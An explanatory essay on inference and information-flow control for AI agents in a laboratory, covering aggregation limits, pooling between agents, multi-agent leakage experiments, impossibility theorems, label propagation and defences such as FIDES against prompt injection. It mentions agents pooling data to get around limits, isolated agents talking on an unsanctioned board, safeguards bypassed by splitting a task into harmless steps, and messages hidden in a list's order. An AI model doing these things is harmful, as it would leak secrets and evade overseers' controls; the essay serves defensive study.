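In 1994 Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia proposed counting what each user had received. A security officer defines a "sensitive concept", such as the employees in Building 1, and sets a threshold for it. The system records which rows each user has seen and counts each row only once. Suppose the threshold is 300 and a user who has seen 280 rows asks for 40 more, of which 25 are repeats. Only 15 are new, so the count rises to 295 and the system answers. A system that added up the sizes of the answers would have reached 320 and refused.

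The method also works when requests describe the same rows in different ways. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1 and nobody else does, a request for Division A counts towards the limit on Building 1. The published version handled only a single table and conditions that required a column to equal a particular value.

The system's refusals can reveal information, because it counts rows the user hasn't seen when deciding whether to answer. If a user with five rows left in their allowance asks for everyone in Building 1 with a degree in cryptography and is refused, they learn that at least six people whose rows they haven't received fit that description.

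Caps suit secrets that take many records to reveal. The laboratory could use one on its table of 10,000 experiment runs, because an agent that read thousands of rows could learn which kinds of experiments tended to succeed. A cap wouldn't have stopped the inference about M31, which needed one evaluation result, a few rows of the job schedule and one total from the ledger.

### The Chinese Wall

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published an access rule that depends on which records a user has seen, not how many. They called it the Chinese Wall policy, after the practice of separating staff at financial firms who advise competing clients. If a firm advises two rival banks and an oil company, an analyst may start with any of the three. After opening one bank's files, the analyst may not open the other's, but may still advise the oil company.

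Ashby and colleagues point out that this isn't strictly an aggregation problem, because the policy applies whether or not the two banks' files are more sensitive together than apart. They compare the policy to a system in which each user may enter only one compartment and chooses it by opening the first file.

The laboratory could treat its evaluation results and job schedule like the rival banks. An agent that had read about M31 in the evaluation results couldn't then open the schedule and find T6's job. Other agents in the Data compartment could still use the schedule, so the team would keep access to both tables. But the rule would work only if the agents didn't tell one another what they had read.

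### When users share what they have

Users can get around caps by pooling their data. Two people who each open three different blocks of the telephone book hold 600 numbers between them, twice the limit, and four people can collect all 1,000. The counting method has the same weakness if it keeps a separate count for each user. Two analysts on opposite sides of a Chinese Wall can likewise share what they know, so that each learns about both banks.

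Ashby and colleagues noted that when access depends on users' discretion, anyone who can read data can make it available to others, but they offered no mechanism for preventing users from pooling what they can read.

Relabelling protects much better against pooling. If A and F are HIGH, LOW users still don't have A or F after they combine everything they can read. Putting a sensitive link in a separate HIGH table has the same advantage. In general, a control is safe against pooling only if everything it gives to the people who might pool is safe as one collection. With a limit of 300 telephone numbers, ten people who might pool can each have 30 different numbers, or all have the same 300, but they can't each have 300 different ones.

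Pooling can also defeat an audit that checks each user separately. Suppose a second agent works in the laboratory's Post-training compartment, and the sum audit lets both agents see the South cluster's October total of 195 thousand chip-hours.

- The Data agent subtracts the 100 thousand that T3 and T4 used. It learns that T6, T8 and T10 together used 95 thousand.
- The Post-training agent subtracts the 45 thousand that T8 and T10 used. It learns that T3, T4 and T6 together used 150 thousand.

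Neither agent alone can work out T6's figure. But if the Post-training agent mentions that its team used 45 thousand chip-hours on South, the Data agent can calculate that T6 used 95 − 45 = 50 thousand. The remark seems harmless because it gives a total over two projects and doesn't mention T6.

An audit that covered both agents together would treat both teams' figures as known. It would refuse the South total to both agents, because T6 would be the only unknown project in it. It could still release the North total, which includes two unknown projects, T5 and T7. This would protect against a single careless message, but the laboratory would lose one of the totals it uses for planning.

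### Whose history counts

Before a laboratory can use any of these controls on AI agents, it has to decide whose history to count. This was fairly clear for a database user with one account, but an agent can start copies of itself, pass work to other agents and act for several people.

| One history for each | Pooling it covers | Pooling it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instance, meaning one running copy of an agent | None, only slow collection by that copy | Restarts, copies and sub-agents |
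| Model | All copies of the same model | Agents that use different models and share files |
| Person directing the agents | All the agents that work for that person | People, or their agents, who exchange results |
| Team | Everyone in the compartment | Exchanges with other compartments |

Counting reads by instance is the easiest method to implement and the least useful. An agent limited to 300 records could start three copies of itself, and the four instances could together read 1,200 records while each stayed within its own limit. This is an example of what Tallam calls aggregation inference.

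Counting queries by model usually groups the wrong agents together. Two copies working for different researchers share weights but don't automatically share what they have read, so one researcher's queries would use up the other's allowance for no reason. If the laboratory trains the model on records of its own sessions, however, what one copy read could influence all the others.

Counting by person is a sensible minimum. It covers restarts, sub-agents, and an adversarial user who runs several agents to get around a limit. It doesn't cover agents that work for different people but write to the same notes. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, warn that data an agent saves to memory in one session can surface in a different user's session.

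A team-wide history covers these exchanges and can be less restrictive than it sounds. If the system counts distinct records, as Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed, twenty agents that all read the same 100 records use 100 of the allowance, not 2,000. However, agents doing unrelated work will sometimes block one another.

A team-wide history also removes the main advantage of a Chinese Wall. Once any agent opened the evaluation results, the whole compartment would lose access to the job schedule. This would have the same effect as relabelling the schedule, except that the choice of which table to restrict would depend on which agent asked first. The laboratory would do better to make that choice itself.

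Keeping its agents apart may not let the laboratory avoid shared histories. METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A laboratory should therefore group agents by whether they could plausibly exchange information, not by whether they have permission to.

Agents can also pass on information without stating it. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain in which each agent builds on the previous one's output but can't read its private data. A later output may still depend statistically on an earlier agent's secrets, so the paper defines leakage over the whole chain instead of agent by agent.

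### Experiments with one questioner and several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether shared histories help AI agents protect information. It used 119 scenarios in which several defending agents each held a table of harmless facts. For example, one agent might know which customer number belonged to which name, and another what each customer had bought. An attacking agent, Alice, questioned them one at a time to work out a fact that none of the tables contained. In one scenario, Alice combined records of flights, payments, personal details and approvals to identify an employee who had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense.

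The researchers gave Alice a correct plan for each scenario, so the experiment tested whether the defenders would hand over the pieces, not whether an attacker could work out which pieces to request. The researchers also included harmless tasks that required the same kind of combination, because a defender could block every attack by refusing every question.

The table below gives the percentage of sensitive inferences that each defence blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded. Alice always ran on Qwen3-32B, and the defenders ran on one of three models.

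| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The same, with the agent's query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what Alice knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
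| Several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared histories and a vote by all agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

A list of sensitive combinations and a query history are roughly what a database auditor would use. With them, GPT-5 blocked 92% of the sensitive inferences, but they did little for the other two models. The history apparently helped only defenders that could reason well about it.

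In the last defence, the agents shared their histories and any one of them could block an answer. This stopped 86% to 90% of the sensitive inferences, but the shared histories may not be the main reason. A single agent that voted several times without seeing the others' histories blocked even more on two of the three models. The clearer benefit of sharing was that fewer harmless tasks failed. On Qwen3-32B, 70% of harmless tasks succeeded with shared histories, against 57% when one agent voted alone. The difference was smaller on Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost disappeared on GPT-5.

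These results are relevant to the laboratory's notes and messages, which have no exact audit. For the ledger, the sum audit is better because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Patil and colleagues also tested only one questioner. If Alice had sent half the questions through a second agent, the defenders would have had to recognise that both sets belonged to one history.

Between 30% and 34% of harmless tasks failed even with shared histories, and slightly more failed when the defenders used only step-by-step reasoning. Some conflict between usefulness and secrecy is probably unavoidable. As Surapani and colleagues observe, an agent that is better at combining sources will derive more facts that none of the sources contain.

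### Experiments with teams of agents

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied what happens when agents share information during ordinary teamwork. They used 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, each with a protected value and rules about who could receive it. They ran each scenario with six team structures, from a pair of agents to groups of seven or ten, and checked messages, shared memory, tool calls and logs as well as the final answers.

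The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure hardly varied with the team's structure, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the structure strongly affected who received the value. When the original pair worked alone, they had no other agents to tell. With one coordinator and six workers, the value reached an agent outside the original pair in 34% to 39% of scenarios. In a seven-agent hierarchy with two layers of managers, it did so in 50% to 52%.

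When all the agents could talk to one another, a group of ten spread the value about as often as a group of four, so larger teams weren't always worse. Leakage also varied by a factor of 150 depending on which software framework coordinated the agents.

Most of this was direct disclosure, in which one agent told another. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested separately for inference by pooling. For 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither was supposed to have the protected value, they asked a language model whether it could recover the value from what the two had seen between them. The model reported 503 successes, but all were mistaken. In 443 cases there was no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one agent already had it word for word.

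The two experiments used different kinds of secrets, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Patil and colleagues, who designed every secret so that someone could derive it from the pieces. Ogundoyin and Ikram protected values such as account numbers and diagnoses, and an account number usually can't be derived from other facts. Their result suggests that agents doing ordinary work don't often leave behind the pieces of such a secret by accident. It is weak evidence about data that are connected by arithmetic or shared dates, as the laboratory's ledger, job schedule and evaluation results are.

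Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that checks which agent is about to receive a protected value and alters the value if that agent isn't authorised. In their test, it reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of authorised disclosures. Removing every protected value the system detected reduced unauthorised disclosure to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of authorised disclosures. Almost all the remaining leaks occurred because the system failed to recognise a protected value in the text.

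In the laboratory, such a filter could stop the Post-training agent from sending its figure of 45 thousand chip-hours to the Data agent if someone had marked the figure as restricted. Otherwise the filter would let it through, because it checks each value on its own and wouldn't detect that this one reveals T6's usage.

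## Outside knowledge and the limits of any general solution

Most of the controls described so far require a list of what the user already knows. The sum audit has to treat every figure the agent learned elsewhere as known, and controlled query evaluation starts from a record of the user's prior knowledge. Differential privacy needs no such list, but it protects single records, not methods. Nobody could write a complete list for a person, and writing one would be even harder for a model trained on much of the world's published research. Some researchers therefore excluded outside knowledge from the problem, while others included it and tried to prove what was still possible.

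### The closed-world assumption

Denning and many later researchers assumed that users reason only within the database. Ashby and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption, and it has two parts: the database must contain both the information a user reasons from and the fact the user infers. (In logic, the same phrase usually means treating anything unrecorded as false, which is a different idea.)

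Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that people use to make inferences. Seven fit the assumption: the names of tables and columns, the rules that values must obey, the values themselves, statistics, other derived data, the presence or absence of a record, and changes to a record over time. The other four are what the data mean to people in the field, specialised knowledge of the subject, common knowledge and common sense. They expected real adversaries to use these four a good deal.

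One step in the agent's inference about model M31 breaks the assumption because it relies on knowing that laboratories test models soon after training them. That isn't in the shared tables, but anyone who has worked in a laboratory knows it.

A designer can get firm guarantees within a closed world. Sowerbutts and Cordingley's Fact Model, for example, describes a database as a set of facts, a set of constraints, and rules for building some facts from others. They call the database secure if every fact that follows from a user's permitted facts is also permitted. They extended the definition to cover what a user learns by running operations, such as trying to add a record. The guarantee covers only the facts and rules that someone has written down.

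By 1996, Ashby and colleagues had judged, though not proved, that a general solution was impossible because nobody could account for external knowledge and human reasoning. Reasoning is a separate problem from knowledge, because people do more than deduce. They also generalise from examples, argue by analogy, use rules of thumb, associate related things, infer that something exists because a record mentions it, and compare statistics. An agent might notice that T7's jobs start and stop in the same pattern as those in a published project on long documents, and guess that T7 is doing similar work. The guess would be reasonable, but a program that looked only for proofs would miss it.

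The only complete solution is to label everything HIGH and give every user a HIGH clearance. This makes unauthorised inference impossible, but people see information they shouldn't, and staff have to manually downgrade much of what they produce. The laboratory would have to give the agent access to all three compartments. The impossibility results matter only to an organisation that wants to keep some access partial.

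### What a program can decide

Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, proposed a policy that takes outside knowledge into account. Users may read an item only if their clearance covers it and if combining it with what they have already read and what they know of the outside world would reveal nothing unauthorised. To enforce this, the database would store real-world information in first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "and", "not", "all" and "some".

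Thuraisingham defined a violation as the existence of a proof that starts from the statements available to a user, including the newest answer, and ends in a statement more sensitive than the user's level allows. Each step in the proof is either one of the available statements or follows from earlier steps.

A program can search for such chains by trying every chain of one step, then every chain of two, and so on. If a violation exists, the program eventually finds it. If none exists, the search may never end, and while it runs nobody can tell whether the data are safe or the program hasn't yet found a violation. Logicians call such a problem semidecidable. Goguen and Meseguer pointed out in 1984 that inference is "at best semidecidable" for most systems of reasoning worth considering. The qualifier "at best" is needed because, for some richer logics, no program can find every violation.

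Security requires the opposite, a proof that there is no leak. A security officer could stop the search after an hour, but would then have to either release answers that might be unsafe or refuse some that were harmless.

Thuraisingham, who had a doctorate in recursion theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute, proved in 1990 that the general inference problem is unsolvable. This means that no single program gives the right answer in every case, though many individual cases may still be easy. That year, John Campbell of the National Security Agency named the proof as one of the important developments in database security. According to Thuraisingham, the proof led researchers to examine particular classes of the problem instead.

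*A Formal Model of Data Privacy*, by Stouppa and Studer, defines when query answers leak private data. In its example, a telephone company publishes a searchable directory, but some customers want to keep their numbers private. The public has the true answers to a set of queries, along with some background knowledge. A customer's private number leaks if it is the same in every possible set of data that fits both the answers and the background knowledge.

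A fact leaks exactly when it follows logically from the public answers and the background knowledge. Checking for leaks is therefore as hard as logical deduction, and how hard that is depends on what the background knowledge may contain.

| Form of the background knowledge | Difficulty of checking for a leak |
|---|---|
| Any statements in first-order logic | No program works in every case |
| Definitions of concepts in a simpler logic called ALC | Always possible, but may take exponential time |
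| The same, with no circular definitions | Always possible in a modest amount of memory, but may be slow |
| Ordinary database constraints, with queries that use only "and" and "there is" | Fast |

The last row covers the joins through which a LOW user could find Acme's clients. The fast method applies the constraints repeatedly until nothing new follows, so it works only with constraints that eventually stop producing new records.

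This model counts information as leaked only if a user can infer it with certainty, so the check would pass even if a customer had the same number in almost all of the possible databases. Stouppa and Studer also left open which updates to the data are safe, so a laboratory whose tables change daily would have to repeat the check.

### Useful answers and the wrong hint

The unsolvability results concern what a program can compute, so they leave open whether a designer with unlimited computing power could release useful data without harming anyone. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database can't meet this standard in general.

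In Dwork and Naor's illustration, exact heights are sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals relatively little, but anyone who also has the average can work out Gross's exact height. They add that a variant of the result threatens the privacy even of people who aren't in the database.

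The same thing could happen with the compute ledger. The laboratory's ten projects used 540 thousand chip-hours in October, an average of 54 thousand each. If someone in Architecture mentions that T6 used 4 thousand less than the average project, the agent can work out that T6 used 50 thousand. The sum audit would allow the overall total, since it covers six projects whose usage the agent doesn't know.

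The general proof uses the database's useful answers to make a key that hides a secret. Suppose the secret is 1011 in bits. Someone who can see the whole database derives a string of the same length, such as 0110, from the answers it will give. They compare the two strings, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, to get the hint, 1101. The hint looks random to anyone without access to the database, but a user who receives the answers can derive 0110 and reverse the comparison to recover 1011.

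The basic version of the theorem has three premises:

- **The answers are informative.** For a secret of ℓ bits, the answers must have at least 3ℓ + Υ bits of min-entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess them all in one try. Υ is a margin needed to derive a clean key.
- **There is something to hide.** The database contains a secret of that length, except with a small probability γ.
- **The database gives some protection.** Without a hint, a user who sees the answers discovers a secret with a probability of at most μ.

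The theorem compares two people who have the hint, only one of whom can query the database. The person with access has a higher chance of learning the secret, by at least 1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ), where ε measures how far the key falls short of perfect randomness. If γ, μ and ε are each 1% and the secret has 10 bits, the difference is about 97 percentage points. For these values, the answers must be so unpredictable that the best guess at all of them together would be right about once in ten trillion tries. A few dozen ordinary statistics could easily meet that requirement.

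Adding noise doesn't avoid the problem. Dwork and Naor also proved a version of the result for answers that are only approximately right, using error-correcting codes so that the user can still recover the key. This version requires the answers to be somewhat more unpredictable. Noise strong enough to prevent this recovery would also make the answers useless.

Dwork and Naor warn against concluding that protection is hopeless. They prove only that one harmful hint exists, for one adversary they call "arguably contrived". Whoever writes the hint must have access to the secret, and a disloyal member of the Architecture team could just tell the agent T6's figure. The result seems more relevant to careless remarks, because a person can give away a secret without stating it and without knowing which totals the listener has.

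### Marks's guarantee

Donald Marks's method of comparing LOW and HIGH values seems at first to contradict this. It rules out any chain of reasoning from certain LOW values to a HIGH value, even one that uses outside facts, unless the HIGH value appears in the database wherever those LOW values do.

This would be a guarantee against all outside knowledge at once, but only if both ends of the chain are in the database, because Marks dropped the closed-world assumption only for the middle of the chain. The laboratory's table has a column listing each project's subject, so the test could cover the fact that T7 is about longer documents, but not T6's attention design, which exists only in code and notes.

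Marks's test also detects only inferences that are right every time. In an earlier example, a rule about test dates identified the right project for 30 of 40 models. The ten exceptions break the implication, so the test would miss a channel that works three times in four. A single wrong entry in the HIGH data could make it miss even a perfectly reliable rule.

Keys create a less obvious difficulty. T8 and T10 are both Post-training projects on the South cluster but have different subjects, so no valid rule can lead from compartment and cluster to subject, and the test would correctly pass those two columns. But the agent can also see when each job started. If a company that sells human ratings announces a delivery to the laboratory the day before T8's job began, the agent can infer that T8 learns from preferences.

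The laboratory could add start times to the test, but each job has its own start time, so every start time would appear to determine a subject. The same is true of project codes. The test would then flag all ten projects and give no useful information.

The method therefore seems able to exclude general rules, but not knowledge about one identifiable project. The hint about Terry Gross was the second kind of knowledge, so the two results are compatible.

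### The work of drawing an inference

The measure INFER, which runs from 0 to 1, doesn't account for how hard an inference is to work out, so a channel's score is a poor guide to how much it leaks in practice. A channel that scores 1 is harmless if nobody can carry out the reasoning but may become dangerous once someone can, even though the data haven't changed.

Better tools can make sensitive information easier to infer. Thuraisingham observed in 2003 that data mining had made the inference problem worse because it let even naive users infer such information.

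An agent can also make tedious inferences practical. Suppose the laboratory has 40 models from hidden projects and 2,000 rows in its job schedule. Checking every model against every job takes 80,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 220 hours, while a short program would finish in less than a second, even though INFER is the same in both cases.

Researchers tried to handle degrees of certainty. Lunt reports that Thuraisingham presented a model at the 1989 workshop in which each row carried a number for how likely it was to be true. The system calculated new numbers for any rows it derived and used them to control partial inferences. The model accounts for how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, but it still doesn't account for the effort needed to reach it.

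### Pretraining as outside knowledge

A language model acquires most of its outside knowledge in pretraining, when it learns from a very large collection of text. For an agent in a laboratory, that collection is likely to include published papers, open-source code and the public work of the laboratory's own staff. Such a model is good at supplying the four kinds of information that the closed-world assumption leaves out.

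A low INFER score can therefore be misleading. Suppose the agent can use its model's background knowledge of the field to narrow T7's subject to two equally likely possibilities before it reads any of the laboratory's files. If the shared tables add no information, INFER is 0, but the agent still has an even chance of guessing the subject correctly.

Models can also combine facts that appeared separately in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained language models on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, and the models tested are now long out of date. But the result suggests that removing every document that states a secret may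 not keep a model from learning it. A laboratory that trained its agent on the Data compartment's files would need to consider what those files imply together.

Agents can look up outside knowledge as well as remember it. Tallam describes work by Li (2026), who showed that language-model agents with web search could link anonymised interviews to specific people. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the task into steps that each looked harmless. Anyone who relies on removing names assumes that readers have only the interviews, but the details that identify someone may be on a university web page.

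The laboratory has an advantage over the designers of the 1980s because it can run the same model many times from the same starting point. Denning and Morgenstern thought it might be impossible to determine how uncertain a user remained, and nobody can make a person forget a file and guess again. The laboratory could ask the model for T7's subject 100 times without any internal files, then 100 times with everything the agent may read. If correct answers rise from 12 to 70, the files contain a channel. If the model is right 70 times in both cases, it can usually guess T7's subject without the files, and they add little.

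### Which limits apply to the laboratory

The unsolvability results barely limit what can be done with the laboratory's shared tables. If each of the six hidden projects has one of eight known subjects, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible combinations. A program can check each combination against the tables and a fixed list of rules, then count those consistent with both. The problem becomes unsolvable when the program has to accept any background knowledge that can be written in first-order logic.

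Even then, the results rule out only a program that is right every time. A program that refuses every request it cannot show to be safe can still prevent inferences that rely on the knowledge it has been given, although it will refuse some harmless requests. The laboratory might accept those unnecessary refusals for T6's design but find them intolerable for the job schedule.

Dwork and Naor's theorem is harder to get around, because more computing power doesn't help and more caution helps only by making the tables less useful. It applies whenever the agent learns enough from the tables that it couldn't have predicted. The laboratory therefore can't certify a useful table as safe against all possible outside knowledge, only against stated knowledge, such as published papers and the agent's own project files. The theorem doesn't show that a harmful hint is likely to reach the agent, so a laboratory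 may reasonably release the table anyway.

The 1996 judgement still describes the most relevant limit for code, notes and experiments. Nobody has a complete list of the facts they contain or of the ways an agent might combine them. Searching them for inference channels can find real ones but cannot show that none are left.

### Retesting with stronger models

These files cannot be proved safe by any theorem, so a finding that a channel is closed applies only to the model tested, with the tools and time it had. Suppose today's model identifies T7's subject in 12 of 100 attempts without the laboratory's files and 13 with them. With the same access rules and records, next year's model might score 14 without the files and 60 with them, because it connects the remark about whole books with the job schedule.

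The laboratory should therefore repeat the test before it gives a new model access, and also when the agent gets web search, a larger computing budget or a model with more recent training data, since any of these can supply a missing step. The test should allow at least as much time and computing as the agent has, because otherwise a failure to guess may show only that the test was too short.

Retesting can't undo earlier access. If the agent copied parts of the job schedule into its notes last year, a stronger model can read those notes even after the laboratory restricts the schedule. To protect a secret for several years, the laboratory would need to test against models that don't exist yet. Testing with its strongest model, including any it hasn't released, can give it some warning. For its most valuable methods, it would be safer never to give the agent access to the revealing files.

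## Labels that follow derived results

A system can record which files an agent has read and give each result the combined label of everything that went into it. This doesn't require anyone to work out what the result reveals, which matters because nobody can list everything an agent might infer from a laboratory's files. If an agent reads files from compartments A and B and writes a summary, the summary carries both labels, and only people admitted to both compartments may read it.

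### Combining labels

Dorothy Denning formalized this idea in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The combined label of two inputs is their least upper bound, the lowest label that dominates both, meaning that every other label that dominates both also dominates it. A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

For military labels, the system takes the higher of the two levels and includes every compartment from either label. A result derived from Secret data in compartment A and Top Secret data in compartment B is labeled Top Secret, compartments A and B. Adding compartment C would also produce a label that dominates both, but it would needlessly exclude readers without access to C.

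Write ⊔ for this operation and λ(d) for the label of an input d. If an agent computes a result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ), then:

λ(r) = λ(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(dⱼ)

The function f doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the system needs no explanation of how the agent reached the result, even when f is a neural network.

Catherine Meadows applied a similar rule to multilevel databases in 1988. Under the Basic Security Principle, as Ashby and colleagues report it, the label of a data item should dominate the labels of all the data that affect it, not just data copied into it. In Jajodia's example, a published constraint requires that A + B < 20, where A is Unclassified and B is Secret. The constraint covers both values, so a designer could label it Secret. Unclassified users could then no longer use it to work out a limit on B, but the database couldn't check their entries against it either, so they might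 enter a value of A that breaks it. Hiding the constraint also doesn't protect B if people already know the constraint from elsewhere.

Ashby and colleagues note that the principle is hard to apply in practice because a database may allow a very large number of inferences and nobody can anticipate them all. Both problems are serious for a designer who has to set every label in advance. A system that records what each program reads can label new results automatically, although someone still has to label the original data.

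### A summary from two compartments

Suppose the laboratory gives a coordinating agent access to both the Data and Architecture compartments. The system keeps one label for the agent's context, meaning everything in the model's input during a session.

| What the agent does | Label of its context |
|---|---|
| Starts a session | None |
| Reads the job schedule, which all compartments share | None |
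| Reads T4's notes on mixing data sources | Data |
| Reads T6's results | Data + Architecture |
| Writes a one-page summary | Data + Architecture, which the summary inherits |

If the agent tries to post the summary in the Data team's channel, the system blocks it because some people there aren't admitted to Architecture. The system would block even a sentence that only repeats T4's notes. To send the Data team a note about T4, the agent has to start a new session and read nothing from Architecture in it. Similarly, someone with a Secret clearance logs in at the Unclassified level to write an Unclassified memo.

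In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also write labels as lists of permitted readers. Combining two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

Under this rule, the summary written for Dr. Chen in RAND's scenario would carry the secret recipe's label, and Dr. Chen couldn't read it until an authorized person lowered the label.

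### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference, a standard for judging whether a whole system keeps HIGH information from LOW users. A system meets it if nothing HIGH users do changes what LOW users see.

Write w for the full sequence of commands that all users give, and purge(w) for the same sequence with every HIGH user's commands removed. Write out(w) for what LOW users see after w. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence w:

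out(w) = out(purge(w))

The laboratory's shared tables fail this test by design. If the Architecture team had never run T6, the agent in the Data compartment would see a different job schedule. The laboratory accepted this interference when it decided to share the schedule.

Noninterference originally applied to deterministic systems, whose outputs depend only on their inputs. Daryl McCullough studied related properties for systems that also behave randomly. In papers from 1987 and 1988, McCullough showed that two parts can each satisfy such a property but leak information when connected.

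A simplified version of McCullough's example has two parts that each receive secret messages from outside and send a random number of secret messages. At some point, each part publicly announces whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. One announcement alone reveals nothing, because the random messages could have made the total odd or even, however many came in.

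Suppose an engineer connects the parts so that each receives whatever the other sends, and both stop counting at the same moment. Both totals then include every message between them. If five messages pass between them and none arrives from outside, both parts output "odd". If one outputs "odd" and the other "even", a LOW observer knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

McCullough proposed a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that still holds after parts are joined. The result matters for AI agents because language models usually generate text partly at random and laboratories connect many of them, so a group of agents may be insecure even if each agent is secure by itself.

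Tallam describes the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Garby and colleagues (2026) proved a form of noninterference for it, but the proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that might have read something HIGH could no longer use any tool that might write where LOW users can see. They use a weaker property, explicit secrecy, instead. Let g describe how the particular steps the agent took change the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, look the same to a LOW user, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

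This definition holds the agent's steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads T6's results and reruns the job only if they are poor. Anyone who sees the rerun in the job schedule learns that the results were poor, even though the schedule contains no part of them. The proof also treats the language model as deterministic.

### Labels that only rise

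Adding an input to a result can raise the result's label but never lower it. Suppose one in ten of the laboratory's documents carries the Architecture label, and each new document draws on five others chosen at random. About 41% of the new documents will carry the label (1 − 0.9⁵). If the next round draws only on these new documents, the share rises to 93%, and after a third round it is practically 100%. Real agents mostly read related documents, so the label would spread more slowly.

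Researchers call this label creep. *APPA* (2026), which describes an information-flow system for agents, proves that each new read can reduce an agent's permissions but never expand them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured the effect in simulated groups of agents. The size of the system and the way its designers divided tools among the agents strongly affected how labels spread. Some features of the network correlated with the loss of usefulness at up to 0.96. Better design reduced the loss but couldn't eliminate it.

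If nobody ever lowers a label, most new work is eventually labeled with every compartment. The laboratory then has to either leave its staff unable to read what their agents produce or give nearly everyone access to everything, which is the limiting case that Ashby and colleagues describe.

The alternative is declassification, in which a trusted person or program reviews a result and lowers its label. The reviewer still has to judge what a well-informed reader could infer from the result, but this inference problem is smaller because the reviewer considers one document instead of everything the agent might ever read.

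The number of reviews may still be unmanageable. If agents produce 200 summaries a day for release and each takes five minutes to review, the laboratory needs almost 17 hours of reviewers' time daily. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as requests accumulate. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but the falling attention is a concern for any system that depends on review. A reviewer would also have trouble spotting a message that a hostile agent had hidden, for example, in the order of a list.

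### Information-flow control for language-model agents

Recent systems for agents mostly try to keep labels from rising unnecessarily, so that people have less to approve. Many also track integrity, meaning whether information comes from a trusted source. An untrusted web page might contain a prompt injection, so these systems don't let an agent that has read the page take important actions without permission.

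Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps sensitive material out of the agent's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the context's label doesn't rise. If the agent needs information about the contents, it can query a second, isolated language model that has no tools and may be restricted to a fixed answer format, such as yes or no.

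A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer where it would forbid free text, since the answer carries at most one bit. This would suit the laboratory's release problem, because someone could approve the question "Does this recipe work better with more code in the data?" once instead of reviewing each new summary. But FIDES labels two yes-or-no answers the same way as one, so the label doesn't show how many the agent has received. The laboratory would have to count them separately, because a long series of answers can reveal an entire number, as it could with Wu's FactGate.

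Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 prompt injection attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against any of the agents they tested. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
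|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only about 8 of those lost points. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are now out of date, so current agents would probably lose less. The benchmark is also a weak test of compartments, because FIDES hid data in this experiment only when they were untrusted, never because they were secret.

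Several other designs address gaps in this approach. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan before running it and adds the label of whatever caused a step to run. It would catch the rerun of T6's job because the decision to rerun it depended on T6's results. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing and tracks which values depend on which. An extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

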